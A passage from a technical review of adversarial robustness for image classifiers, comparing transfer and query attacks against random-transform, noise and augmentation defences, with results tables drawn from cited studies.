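Running an attack for more steps can make it transfer less well. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, attacked a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet-style images and tested the resulting images on other networks. One-step FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 49.2% of the time and a VGG-16 54.6% of the time. Ten-step FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 99.6% of the time but the VGG-16 only 36.5% of the time, because the extra steps had tuned the perturbation to the ResNet-50.

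Adding a transform to the target network should make it differ more from the surrogate, since the transform changes the target's gradient and may remove details that the attacker tuned to the surrogate. But transfer attackers usually use their whole perturbation budget to raise the loss, and the usual budget in transfer studies is 16/255, four times the 4/255 common in white-box tests on ImageNet. Perturbations that large can prevent the transform from restoring the correct prediction.

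### Rehearsing the transform on the surrogate

The attacker can also apply transforms to the surrogate's input while building the attack. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, describe this as attacking an implicit ensemble. With surrogate f and transforms T₁ to T_N, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f(T_i(x+\delta)),\, y\big)$$

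Each transform followed by the surrogate acts as one member of the ensemble. Averaging the members' gradients keeps the part they share and shrinks the parts specific to each. In the example above, if ten transformed copies each had an independent u, the averaged u would have length 2/√10 ≈ 0.63 and the cosine would rise from 0.2 to 0.38. The real gain is smaller because all the copies pass through the same weights. Liu and colleagues add that two copies that look different to a person can still produce nearly the same response in the network's early layers, and the second gradient then adds little.

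The calculation is the same as EOT, except that the attacker doesn't need to know which transform the target uses. Each of the defender's transforms has a counterpart among these attacks:

- The diverse-input attack randomly resizes and pads the image at each step, with a set probability, before computing the gradient. This is nearly the same operation as Xie and colleagues' defence, and Cihang Xie led the work on both.
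- The translation-invariant attack looks for a perturbation that works on shifted copies of the image. It assumes that shifting the image simply shifts the gradient, so averaging over many shifts amounts to blurring one gradient with a kernel W. The update becomes α sign(W ∗ ∇L), where ∗ is convolution. The blur removes rapid changes from the gradient, which gives a perturbation made of broader patches that a smoothing filter can't easily remove.
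- Variance tuning averages gradients over random points near the current image, which amounts to adding noise. Spectrum simulation adds Gaussian noise and then randomly rescales the image's frequencies.
- MaskBlock blanks one block of the image at a time and adds up the gradients.

### Success rates against defended models

Wang, Ge and colleagues ran these attacks under the same conditions, with the ResNet-50 surrogate, ten steps and a budget of 16/255. The table gives the share of images that each target misclassified. VGG-16 and ViT, a vision transformer, have no defence. The learned denoiser is a network trained to remove perturbations. The diffusion purifier adds noise to the image, then removes it with a generative model. All attacks below the first row use momentum.

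| Attack | VGG-16 | ViT | Learned denoiser | Randomized smoothing | Diffusion purifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step FGSM | 36.5% | 7.5% | 5.9% | 26.2% | 8.7% |
| With momentum | 57.9% | 14.5% | 17.9% | 27.4% | 13.3% |
| MaskBlock | 64.3% | 17.0% | 21.5% | 28.0% | 14.4% |
| Diverse inputs | 71.0% | 27.5% | 42.0% | 28.8% | 19.9% |
| Translation-invariant | 57.9% | 15.3% | 25.4% | 32.5% | 32.3% |
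| Variance tuning | 70.8% | 31.9% | 47.5% | 30.5% | 22.9% |
| Spectrum simulation | 88.8% | 50.7% | 72.9% | 36.5% | 35.0% |
| Operator-perturbation (OPS) | 98.8% | 90.6% | 98.1% | 69.4% | 88.9% |

Blurring the gradient hardly helps attacks on the two undefended networks, but it more than doubles their success rate against the diffusion purifier and works better than diverse inputs against randomized smoothing. We would expect this if those defences mainly remove fine detail. Masking helps little against any target. OPS, which combines many transforms with random perturbations, succeeds most of the time against every defence in the table.

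Randomized smoothing looks the most resistant to OPS, and the comparison probably understates its resistance to the weaker attacks. The success rate counts every wrong answer, including images the model would get wrong without an attack. Ten-step FGSM transfers poorly to everything else, so most of its 26.2% success rate against randomized smoothing probably comes from such images. If so, diverse inputs caused only two or three points of additional error, while OPS caused more than 40.

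In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation*, Guo, Wan and colleagues (2025) attacked random resizing and padding, among other defences, also at a budget of 16/255. Their own attack blurs the image with a Gaussian kernel, shrinks it in several ways, and averages the gradients over seven versions. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the diverse-input attack fooled the resizing defence 8.0% of the time, the translation-invariant attack 12.0% and the blurring attack 25.3%. Adding diverse inputs to the blurring attack raised its success rate to 38.2%. With an Inception-ResNet surrogate, which is closer to the target, the blurring attack alone reached 50.1%.

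The low figures at the start of that range are not mainly due to the resizing. The target seems to be Xie and colleagues' competition entry, which put the random step in front of an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet. Guo, Wan and colleagues also attacked an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet with no random step:

| Surrogate and attack | Without random resizing | With random resizing |
|---|---|---|
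| Inception-v3, diverse inputs | 9.4% | 8.0% |
| Inception-v3, blurring attack | 27.2% | 25.3% |
| Inception-ResNet, diverse inputs | 17.7% | 18.3% |
| Inception-ResNet, blurring attack | 56.0% | 50.1% |

If the two targets share a base network, random resizing stopped at most 6% of the attacks here, and most of the protection came from adversarial training.

### When resizing weakens the attack

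Attackers often use diverse inputs, which randomly resize the image, by default. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) found that this helps the attack with some surrogates and hurts it with others. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with a momentum attack at 16/255, with and without random resizing, and averaged the success rate over four ordinary target networks.

| Surrogate | Without resizing | With resizing |
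|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 44.0% | 58.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 76.0% | 65.7% |

The adversarially trained surrogate lost points on all four targets, including 5 on Inception-v3 and 16 on ConvNeXt. On CIFAR-10, two adversarially trained surrogates lost 7 to 8 points, while an ordinary one gained up to 4. On CIFAR-100, the effect was at most 1.5 points and the pattern did not hold.

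Jiang and Chen suggest that a trade-off between bias and variance explains this. Resizing always moves the gradient away from the one for the real image, which weakens the attack, but averaging over resized copies removes noise from the gradient, which strengthens it. The benefit is larger than the harm for an ordinary network, whose gradient is noisy, but adversarial training leaves little noise to remove. Jiang and Chen measured both bias and variance and found the expected pattern, though they call the mechanism only a candidate.

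An evaluation that uses an adversarially trained surrogate with resizing on will therefore make a defence look stronger than it is. However, the targets in Jiang and Chen's ImageNet test had no transform in front of them, so their result doesn't show whether an attacker should apply resizing when crafting attacks on a target that resizes. It also seems to conflict with Fenaux and colleagues' finding that undefended surrogates work better against undefended targets. The best surrogate probably depends on the models and the budget.

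### The Barrage of Random Transforms against black-box attackers

BaRT eventually failed against white-box attackers. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested whether it would do better against black-box ones. They trained BaRT networks on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing, and let the attacker build a surrogate as follows:

1. Take some or all of the target's training images and discard their labels.
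2. Query the defended model for new labels, and train a small network on them.
3. Shift each image in a direction that changes the small network's output, query the target for labels on the shifted images, and retrain. Repeat for four rounds.
4. Attack the small network and submit the results to the target.

A weaker attacker trains the surrogate on the original labels and sends no queries. Mahmood and colleagues report how much each defence raises or lowers accuracy relative to an undefended network. The accuracies below, for CIFAR-10 under the momentum attack, are the undefended network's accuracy plus these differences. The number after BaRT is the maximum number of transforms applied to an image.

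| Attacker | No defence | BaRT-1 | BaRT-4 | BaRT-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 92.8% | 85.7% | 75.1% | 48.7% |
| Queries, 1% of training data | 79.3% | 89.6% | 73.3% | 46.8% |
| Queries, 25% of training data | 59.7% | 68.6% | 52.5% | 38.9% |
| Queries, all training data | 25.9% | 39.8% | 44.3% | 38.2% |
| No queries, all training data | 38.4% | 47.3% | 44.5% | 36.5% |

(The attacked images seem to be ones that the undefended network classified correctly. Its accuracy under the weakest attacks reaches 99%, above its clean accuracy. This makes the comparison somewhat unfair to BaRT, whose ordinary errors count against it.)

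BaRT-10's accuracy varies little between attackers, from 36% to 47%. This is not far below its clean accuracy, so the transforms disrupt much of the transferred perturbation. But they also disrupt the image itself, and a user would be better off with no defence unless the attacker had nearly all the training data. BaRT-1, which applies a single random transform, had a better trade-off. It gained 9 to 14 percentage points against the attackers in the table and lost 7 on clean images.

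Mahmood and colleagues describe BaRT's improvement on CIFAR-10 as marginal, their word for any gain under 25 points. On Fashion-MNIST the gain exceeded 25 points against the strongest attacker, but the version with up to six transforms lost 15 points of clean accuracy. They conclude that defenders have to choose transforms separately for each dataset. None of their attacks applied transforms when crafting adversarial examples on the surrogate, so an attacker who used diverse inputs or a blurred gradient might have succeeded more often.

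Mahmood and colleagues also tested a defence that classifies many randomly resized and padded copies of an image and retrains only the last stage of the classifier. Against the strongest attacker on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 24.9%, a percentage point lower than the undefended network's. They point out that this defence had the same convolutional layers as the undefended network, while all of BaRT's layers had been retrained. This suggests that BaRT resists transferred attacks partly because its weights are different, and not only because of its transforms at test time.

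### How noise corrupts a query attack

Mahmood and colleagues left pure query attacks out of their tests because even a little randomness seemed to defeat them. A score-based query attack tries to reduce the gap f(x) between the model's score for the correct class and its highest score for any other class. Without a gradient, the attacker estimates one from two queries:

$$g = \frac{f(x+\mu u) - f(x)}{\mu}\,u$$

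Here u is a random direction and μ is the size of the probe. Other attacks skip the estimate, such as the Square attack, which changes a random square of the image and keeps the change if the gap shrinks. Both kinds of attack rely on the difference between two model outputs, which is small when the probe is small.

*On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) gives an example with one input value. The attacker queries x = 1.000 and x = 1.001 to estimate the slope. The defender adds noise of 0.08 to the first query and −0.03 to the second, so the model receives 1.080 and 0.971. The attacker believes the input rose by 0.001 when it fell by 0.109, so the estimated slope is meaningless.

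Noise disrupts attacks differently when they receive only the top predicted label. These label-only attacks keep the image close to the decision boundary and use binary search to measure the distance to it, so even small noise can flip the label. Byun and colleagues report that noise hindered eight attacks, four of them label-only. The defence takes one line of code and reduces clean accuracy only slightly. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.13% to 75.47% with σ = 0.01 and to 73.91% with σ = 0.02.

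How much noise a defender needs depends on the attacker's probe. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analysed Gaussian noise of size ν on each query. The attacker then measures

$$f(x+\mu u+\nu v_1) - f(x+\nu v_2)$$

where v₁ and v₂ are the defender's separate draws. If the network is roughly linear over these distances, the probe changes the score by an amount proportional to μ and the noise adds an error proportional to √2 ν. Only the ratio ν/μ matters. When both use Gaussian directions, the measured difference has the correct sign 80% of the time at a ratio of 0.5, 70% at a ratio of 1, and 57% at a ratio of 3.

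Qin and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of queries an attacker needs, which grows with (ν/μ + √2/2)². Compared with no noise, the bound is about six times higher when the noise (ν) is the same size as the probe (μ), and about fifteen times higher when the noise is twice as large. The attacker may need fewer queries than the bound allows. In their experiments, NES, an attack that estimates gradients in this way, almost never failed when ν and μ were both 0.01.

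The attacker can use larger probes, but these give a poorer estimate of the local slope. Raising the probe size μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased NES's failure rate on ImageNet from 5.1% to 22.8%. The defender can fine-tune the network on noisy images so that it tolerates a larger ν. Qin and colleagues also added noise to an adversarially trained network, which improved its accuracy under the Square attack by up to 23.1 points.

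By this measure Han's Gaussian noise is large, since it is three times the attacker's budget and the ratio would be at least 3. Kernel smoothing does nothing to disrupt a query attack, because it isn't random. The attacker measures exact differences through the filter and so gets the defended model's gradient without knowing the filter is there.

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) tested input noise against five score-based attacks that do not adjust for it. Each attack had up to 10,000 queries per image and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. The table gives the attacks' success rates against a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

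| Attack | CIFAR-10, no noise | CIFAR-10, σ = 0.01 | CIFAR-10, σ = 0.02 | ImageNet, no noise | ImageNet, σ = 0.01 | ImageNet, σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.5% | 96.3% | 88.4% | 99.3% | 97.0% | 83.8% |
| Bandit | 100% | 46.6% | 54.9% | 99.6% | 53.2% | 53.3% |
| Square | 100% | 89.8% | 79.0% | 100% | 85.9% | 75.5% |
| SignHunter | 100% | 73.7% | 60.3% | 100% | 64.5% | 52.2% |
| ZO-signSGD | 94.6% | 88.1% | 75.5% | 79.2% | 77.0% | 67.6% |

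Every attack in the table still succeeds about half the time or more, except Bandit in one column. These results are much less favourable than Byun and colleagues' claim that small noise neutralises most query attacks.

The effect of noise depends heavily on the attack's perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 1, noise with σ = 0.01 cut the Square attack's success from 97.8% to 32.4%. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the attack still succeeded 99.7% of the time. Noise barely reduced the success of a sparse attack that changed ten pixels, from 99.1% to 98.4%. Large changes presumably produce score differences that an attack can still detect despite small noise.

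### Averaging the noise away

An attacker who knows about the noise can send the same query k times and average the answers, which divides the error by √k. At a ratio of 1, averaging ten answers at each point raises the share of correct signs from 70% to 87%.

Byun and colleagues argue that averaging not only takes more queries but is also limited, because in a nonlinear network the average answer around x differs from the answer at x. Their example is F(x) = xᵀx with d inputs, whose average under noise is xᵀx + dσ². For an ImageNet picture with σ = 0.01, the extra term is about 15. But this term is the same for every x, so it cancels when the attacker subtracts one averaged answer from another. In general, the attacker has to fool the noisy model, and averaging estimates how that model behaves, so they don't need to recover the noiseless one.

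Dashtbani and colleagues added averaging to the Square attack and ran it on CIFAR-10. They compared input noise with their own defence, random logit scaling, which multiplies the model's raw scores by a random factor and leaves the input unchanged. In this test, the factor was between 0.5 and 1,000.

| Answers averaged per query point | Input noise, σ = 0.01 | Input noise, σ = 0.02 | Random logit scaling |
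|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.8% | 57.0% | 36.3% |
| 5 | 77.4% | 67.2% | 41.2% |
| 10 | 82.7% | 74.2% | 42.5% |
| 25 | 97.0% | 94.9% | 75.7% |
| 50 | 92.8% | 91.4% | 70.1% |
| 100 | 83.7% | 84.9% | 73.2% |

The attack's success rate against input noise is reported overall as almost 80%, which fits the results for ten answers. With 25 answers, it succeeds nearly every time. Success then declines with more answers, probably because the limit of 10,000 queries allows only 100 steps at 100 queries per step.

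Averaging may deserve less credit than the first three rows suggest. Those runs all had 1,000 steps, so the attacker who averaged ten answers also sent ten times as many queries. In the earlier test, the Square attack without averaging succeeded 89.8% of the time when it could use all 10,000. A long run of noisy steps does some of the averaging by itself, as Gao and colleagues found for white-box attacks. (The tests don't match perfectly. With 1,000 queries and no averaging, another of the study's experiments gives a success rate of 76.1%, not 56.8%.)

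Random logit scaling withstood attack longer than input noise did. It never changes the predicted label, so it doesn't reduce clean accuracy, but it also does nothing against label-only attacks. An attacker who receives all the scores might not need to average them. The random factor multiplies every raw score equally, so dividing the gap between two classes' scores by the gap between two others would cancel it. The averaging test doesn't include that step.

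Qin and colleagues add noise only once per query, because voting over many noisy copies would average out the noise, which the attacker would otherwise have to do.

Noise does increase the number of queries an attack needs. Without a defence, successful Square attacks on CIFAR-10 needed 115 queries on average. Against noise with σ = 0.01, they needed 310 without averaging and 1,829 when the attacker averaged ten answers. This gives the model's owner more chances to notice or stop the attack, but with a limit of 1,000 queries per image, the attack without averaging would still have succeeded 76.1% of the time.

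## Does training on transformed inputs strengthen the defence or weaken it?

A network makes more mistakes on clean inputs when noise, masks or blur are applied only at test time, so defenders often train it on transformed inputs too. Some studies find that this training makes the network more robust, and others find that it removes the transform's protection. Both findings can be right, because training changes the network's weights and also how it reacts to the transform at test time.

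### Noisy copies as a defence

Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, proposed training on noisy copies as a defence in itself, with no transform at test time. The network minimises its average loss over the noise as well as over the data:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \mathbb{E}_{\eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\left[L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\right]$$

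Adversarial training has the same form but replaces the inner average with a maximum over perturbations. The average takes far less computation to estimate. Zantedeschi and colleagues drew ten noisy copies of each training image, with σ = 0.3 for MNIST and σ = 0.05 for CIFAR-10, and needed no extra gradients to make them. They argued that adversarial training protects a network in only a few directions around each image, usually one, while noise covers many. They also expected Gaussian noise to make the network's confidence fall gradually with distance from a training image.

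One white-box test increased an FGSM perturbation until the label changed. The perturbation needed rose from 0.20 of the image's norm without a defence to 0.44 with noise training. A network trained on FGSM examples, which is a weak baseline, reached only 0.23.

They also built attacks on an undefended ResNet and used them against other networks. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies. JSMA, the Jacobian saliency map attack, repeatedly changes the most influential pixel.

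| Attack | No defence | Noise training |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 51.55% | 59.96% |
| FGSM after a random step | 57.22% | 71.93% |
| DeepFool | 77.76% | 76.80% |
| JSMA | 76.85% | 76.45% |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 | 77.79% | 76.61% |

Noise training helped against both versions of FGSM but scored slightly below the undefended network against the other three attacks, none of which was PGD. Those three search for small perturbations, which transfer poorly, so most of the errors in the last three rows are probably mistakes the networks would also make on clean images. Zantedeschi and colleagues conclude that their methods consistently beat the other defences on CIFAR-10. Plain noise training did, but every defence they tested scored below the undefended network in those three rows.

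### From errors in noise to distance from the boundary

There is a good reason to expect some benefit. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, connect a classifier's error rate in noise with the distance to its nearest error. Suppose a linear classifier gets an image right and its decision boundary is a distance d away. Gaussian noise moves the image towards or away from the boundary by a random amount with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The noisy copy therefore crosses the boundary with probability μ = Φ(−d/σ), which we can turn round:

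$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

If the classifier gets 1% of an image's noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1, the boundary is 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23 away from the image, since Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a typical noise vector at this σ has length 0.1 × √3072 ≈ 5.5. The nearest error is therefore more than 20 times closer to the image than a typical noisy copy is, because nearly all of the noise runs parallel to the boundary.

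Networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula. For each test image they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most images fell close to the line the formula predicts, whether the network had ordinary, noisy or adversarial training. The fit is loose for single images. For one photograph of a panda, the network classified 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts that error at a distance of 0.25, and PGD found it at 0.19. But an attack allowed to choose any wrong label found an error at 0.024, in a region that noise presumably almost never hits.

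For noisy images, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality also limits how far away errors can be, for any classifier. If the error rate in noise is μ, with μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary achieves this limit, and curving the boundary cannot increase the distance beyond it.

Training on noise lowers μ and so pushes the boundary outwards. The trouble is how slowly the distance grows as the errors disappear. At σ = 0.1, the formula gives:

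| Error rate in noise | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |

To keep errors outside the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a classifier could misclassify only about one noisy copy in 3.5 million.

Networks trained on noise fall far short of this. Ford and colleagues trained and tested one at σ = 0.1, and about 40% of test images had an error rate of at least 0.1%. By the formula, each of those images has an adversarial example within 0.31. More noise raises σ in the formula but also raises the error rate. When the test noise matched the training noise, test accuracy was 90.4% at σ = 0.075, 77.5% at 0.15 and 62.2% at 0.25. At σ = 0.15 the network classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly, so it had fitted the training set without learning to handle noise on new images.

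The same arithmetic explains why Goodfellow and colleagues gained almost no robustness from training on random noise as large as the attack budget. If a linear classifier's weights are all about the same size, an ℓ∞ attacker who changes every pixel by ε can move an image √n × ε towards the boundary, which is 28ε for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. If the classifier mislabels one in a million copies of the image with Gaussian noise of σ = ε, the boundary is only 4.8ε away, well within the attacker's reach.

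Ford and colleagues call the resulting gain in adversarial robustness moderate. In their tests, adversarial training increased the distance to the nearest error more than noise training did, but noise training improved accuracy on noisy images more. Training with noise at σ = 0.1 also lowered accuracy on low-contrast CIFAR-10 images from 92.2% to 58.9%.

They suggest measuring accuracy in noise as an easy check on other defences. Adaptive attacks had already defeated colour-depth reduction, JPEG compression, total variation minimisation and random resizing, and none of the four improved accuracy in noise. But the check can mislead. An adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues resists small perturbations but scored 78.2% in noise at σ = 0.3, against 96.9% for an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network seems to work by pushing each pixel to black or white, which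 makes its decision boundary far from linear.

*Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) describes two detectors of faulty products, trained with Gaussian noise of up to σ = 0.1 and attacked with PGD at a budget of 2/255, or about 0.008. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a faulty item a higher score than a sound one, so random guessing scores 50%. The attack cut average AUC from 99.2% to 0.45% for one detector and from 97.8% to 2.7% for the other, almost completely reversing the ranking. The training noise did not protect the detectors, even though its maximum σ was more than ten times the attack budget.

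### Why a random transform protects less after retraining

All of that concerns networks that face the attacker with no transform in front of them. Gao and colleagues studied defences that keep a random transform at test time and train on transformed inputs to win back accuracy. They call a classifier F invariant to a transform t if

$$F(t(x)) = F(x)$$

for every input x and every random draw of t. If that holds for adversarial inputs as well, then F(t(x + δ)) = F(x + δ), and the attack works exactly as it would with no transform. Training on transformed inputs aims at invariance, so a perfectly successful retraining would leave the transform with nothing to do.

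For the steps in between, they use the one-number example described earlier, where the two classes are normal distributions around +1 and −1 and the defence adds noise with mean 1. They prove that the robustness the defence provides in this example strictly decreases as the defended classifier becomes more invariant. They measure robustness only on inputs that were classified correctly before the attack. On that measure, the noise seemed to help at first, raising robust accuracy from 82% to 86%.

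Splitting the noisy, untrained stage by class, again with σ = 1 and an attack budget of 0.5, shows where the apparent gain comes from. The noise moves every input up by 1 on average. Inputs from the positive class now centre on 2, well above the threshold at 0. The classifier gets 92.1% of them right before the attack and 85.6% after it, so 93% of the correct answers stay correct. Inputs from the negative class now centre on the threshold. The classifier gets half of them wrong before the attack, and only 72% of its correct answers stay correct after it. Counting only inputs that were correct before the attack excludes half of the negative class, which gives the positive class nearly two thirds of the weight.

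So the theorem's ordering of the stages holds for one measure of robustness, but in this example the order reverses when robustness is measured over all inputs. By both measures, the fully invariant classifier at the end point is exactly as vulnerable as the undefended one.

Their experiments are harder to explain away. They defended a ResNet-34 that classified 96.9% of Imagenette images correctly, using either up to six of BaRT's random transforms or Gaussian noise of up to σ = 0.5. Then they fine-tuned the network on training images transformed the same way. The defended network took a majority vote over 500 predictions, and the attacker ran an adaptive version of PGD through the defence at a budget of 8/255.

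Fine-tuning brought clean accuracy with BaRT back above 90%, but the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%, leaving robust accuracy close to zero by any measure. The attack also grew stronger as fine-tuning went on, which fits the theorem. Gaussian noise showed a weaker effect in the same direction. At σ of 0.3 or more, targeted attacks almost never succeeded against the original network but succeeded far more often after fine-tuning.

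I would put less weight on the noise result, at least before fine-tuning, because a network that has never seen such heavy noise may give the same few answers whatever the picture. An attacker would then find it hard to control its answers, even if many of them were wrong.

### Separating the weights from the transform

Training on noisy inputs can make a network more robust while reducing the benefit of adding noise at test time. Suppose, for example, that each input has two values, y and 0.1y, where the label y is +1 or −1. A classifier with weights (0, 10) uses only the small value, and one with weights (1, 0) uses only the large one. Both are always right on clean inputs. In noise with σ = 0.1, the first is wrong 16% of the time and the second almost never, so training on noisy copies favours the second. Its nearest adversarial example is 1 away from the input instead of 0.1, even when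 the defender adds no noise at test time.

Gao and colleagues' example has only one input value, so retraining can move the threshold but can't make the model rely on a better value. They say they are studying what the transform contributes, not the robustness of the model behind it.

To separate the robustness a network learned in training from the effect of the transform at test time, a researcher needs to measure the retrained network's robust accuracy with the transform on and off, and compare both with an ordinary network's. Any gain over the ordinary network that remains with the transform off is in the weights. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) similarly recommends testing a deterministic counterpart of every random defence, and finds that defences often keep their robustness without the randomness. Randomness also protects poorly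 against an attacker who can try again. If an adversarial input fools a random defence 10% of the time, an attacker who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

Han's networks used the transforms in both training and testing, so their robust accuracy combines the effects of both. The networks had not become fully invariant to the transforms, since the one with Gaussian noise still lost more than six points of clean accuracy.

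Two things complicate the picture. A retrained network can tolerate stronger noise, as Dziedzic and Krishnan found, so a defender can turn the noise up again after training. And retraining is not always necessary against weaker attackers. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) disputes an earlier suggestion that transforms help only if the network has trained on them, and proposes a randomised version of feature squeezing for networks that are already trained. Adaptive attacks defeated it, along with the two other random defences in the comparison, though more randomness made the attacks harder. (Classifiers with certified radii are a separate case. They train on noise because their guarantee depends on being right about noisy copies.)

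### Transforms inside adversarial training

The defender can also combine the two kinds of training, by transforming each training input first and attacking the result:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, t(x)+\delta, y)\right]$$

The transform is gone at test time, so a white-box attacker has exact gradients and the problem of invariance doesn't arise.

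Adversarial training has a weakness that transforms might be expected to fix. In robust overfitting, robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising while robust accuracy on new images falls. More varied training data should help, yet three groups had tried stronger augmentation and found no gain. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, found that the missing ingredient was weight averaging. At each training step the defender updates a second set of weights,

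$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\theta' + (1-\tau)\theta$$

with τ = 0.999, and uses θ′ for the final network. They compared several transforms on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a mixture of strong attacks that included AutoAttack. "Pad and crop" shifts the image by up to four pixels, and CutMix replaces a patch of one image with a patch of another. The table gives robust accuracy for one network design.

| Training transform | Without averaging | With averaging |
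|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27% | 49.74% |
| Pad and crop | 53.66% | 54.44% |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.50% |

With averaging, CutMix gains about five points and simple cropping gains less than one, but without it CutMix is no better than cropping. On the largest network, CutMix raised robust accuracy from 57.17% to 60.07%, and clean accuracy rose as well. On the small ResNet-18, robust accuracy rose by less than two points and clean accuracy fell by 2.6, so a network needs some spare capacity to benefit.

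According to Rebuffi and colleagues, this happens because CutMix prevents robust overfitting, so the network's robust accuracy stays level late in training while its individual predictions keep changing. Each of three snapshots from one run made, on average, 888 errors out of 10,000 that neither of the others made. Averaging the weights acts much like a vote among such snapshots. With cropping, the later snapshots have already deteriorated, so including them makes the averaged network worse.

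Cutout, which blanks a patch and so is the nearest relative of segment masking, also beat simple cropping once they averaged the weights. It worked best with patches 20 pixels wide on images 32 pixels wide. It didn't prevent robust overfitting, however, and gained less from averaging than CutMix. MixUp, which blends two whole images and their labels, added only 0.91 points to cropping. Rebuffi and colleagues suspect that blending destroys fine local detail, while patching leaves it intact everywhere outside the joins. If so, blur and heavy noise would be poor choices here, but these experiments did not include them. (Dziedzic and Krishnan did get better results from noise layers with adversarial training than from adversarial training alone.)

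Much of the benefit comes from the simplest transforms. In the table, cropping alone adds 11.4 points without averaging. *TASER* (2026) reports a similar gain for TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked inputs. Its AutoAttack accuracy rose from 22.0% with no augmentation to 34.4% with flips and crops. The paper's own method, which adds a smoothness penalty, gained 7.4 points without augmentation but lost 8.7 points with it. An improvement measured without augmentation may therefore disappear or reverse once the usual augmentation is added.

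Later work has mostly looked for better mixtures of transforms. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) tested transforms one at a time on a version of CIFAR-10 with few examples of some classes. Only changing the contrast improved robustness, and three other colour changes clearly reduced it. Those three did help as part of a varied set, which suggests that variety matters more than any single transform. *AROID* (2023) learns a separate augmentation policy for each image, and warns that accuracy and robustness fall if the transformed images become too hard for the network to fit. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) addresses the same risk by training on simple and complex transforms together, again with weight averaging.

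### Transforms without adversarial training

Without adversarial examples in training, the same transforms provide very little protection. In *The Power of Many*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a large network on CIFAR-10 with each of ten standard augmentations. Under PGD attack, the undefended network kept 0.43% accuracy. Accuracy was 0.80% with random erasing (which blanks a rectangle), 2% to 4% with automatically chosen mixtures of transforms, and 6.22% with MixUp. The best of the ten, another mixing method, reached 13.73%.

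Even MixUp's small gain may have little to do with mixing images. MixUp also mixes the labels, which teaches the network to be less certain. When Wang, Li and colleagues removed these soft labels, MixUp's accuracy under what appears to be FGSM fell from 21.14% to 3.91%, below the undefended network's 4.60%. Adding soft labels to random erasing raised its accuracy from 5.59% to 41.56%. This gain may overstate its robustness, because soft labels can flatten the loss around an image, which hinders one-step attacks most. In their CIFAR-100 results, FGSM reduced the MixUp network's accuracy to 7.53% but PGD only to 15.15%, which is one of the warning signs of obfuscated gradients.

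In other settings, MixUp reduces robustness. *AGVBench* (2026), a benchmark for identifying people by their veins, reports that MixUp cut accuracy under PGD from 30.45% to 4.87%. The paper attributes the drop to soft labels, which it says blur the boundaries between classes. Soft labels are also credited with MixUp's benefit on CIFAR-10.

*Countering Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Gao, 2021) reports a contrary result from fine-tuning ImageNet networks on compressed images with added Gaussian noise. Accuracy was 30.85% under PGD at a budget of 4/255 and 63.01% on clean images, compared with 30.18% and 55.45% for a fast form of adversarial training. The fine-tuning took 22 hours and the fast adversarial training took 12. The robustness is far above what noise training achieves elsewhere. Compression leaves PGD without a usable gradient, so if the attack did not use BPDA, missing gradients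 could explain why the two methods had similar accuracy under PGD.

Robust accuracy may be too coarse to show what augmentation does. In *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, Olivier and Raj (2023) measured how many input values an attacker needs to control. They set the perturbation of every value at random to plus or minus the full budget, then let the attacker choose the signs for a random subset of the values. Their measure is the average size of the smallest subset that lets the attacker fool the network. For an undefended ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the attacker needed to control only 57 of the 3,072 values.

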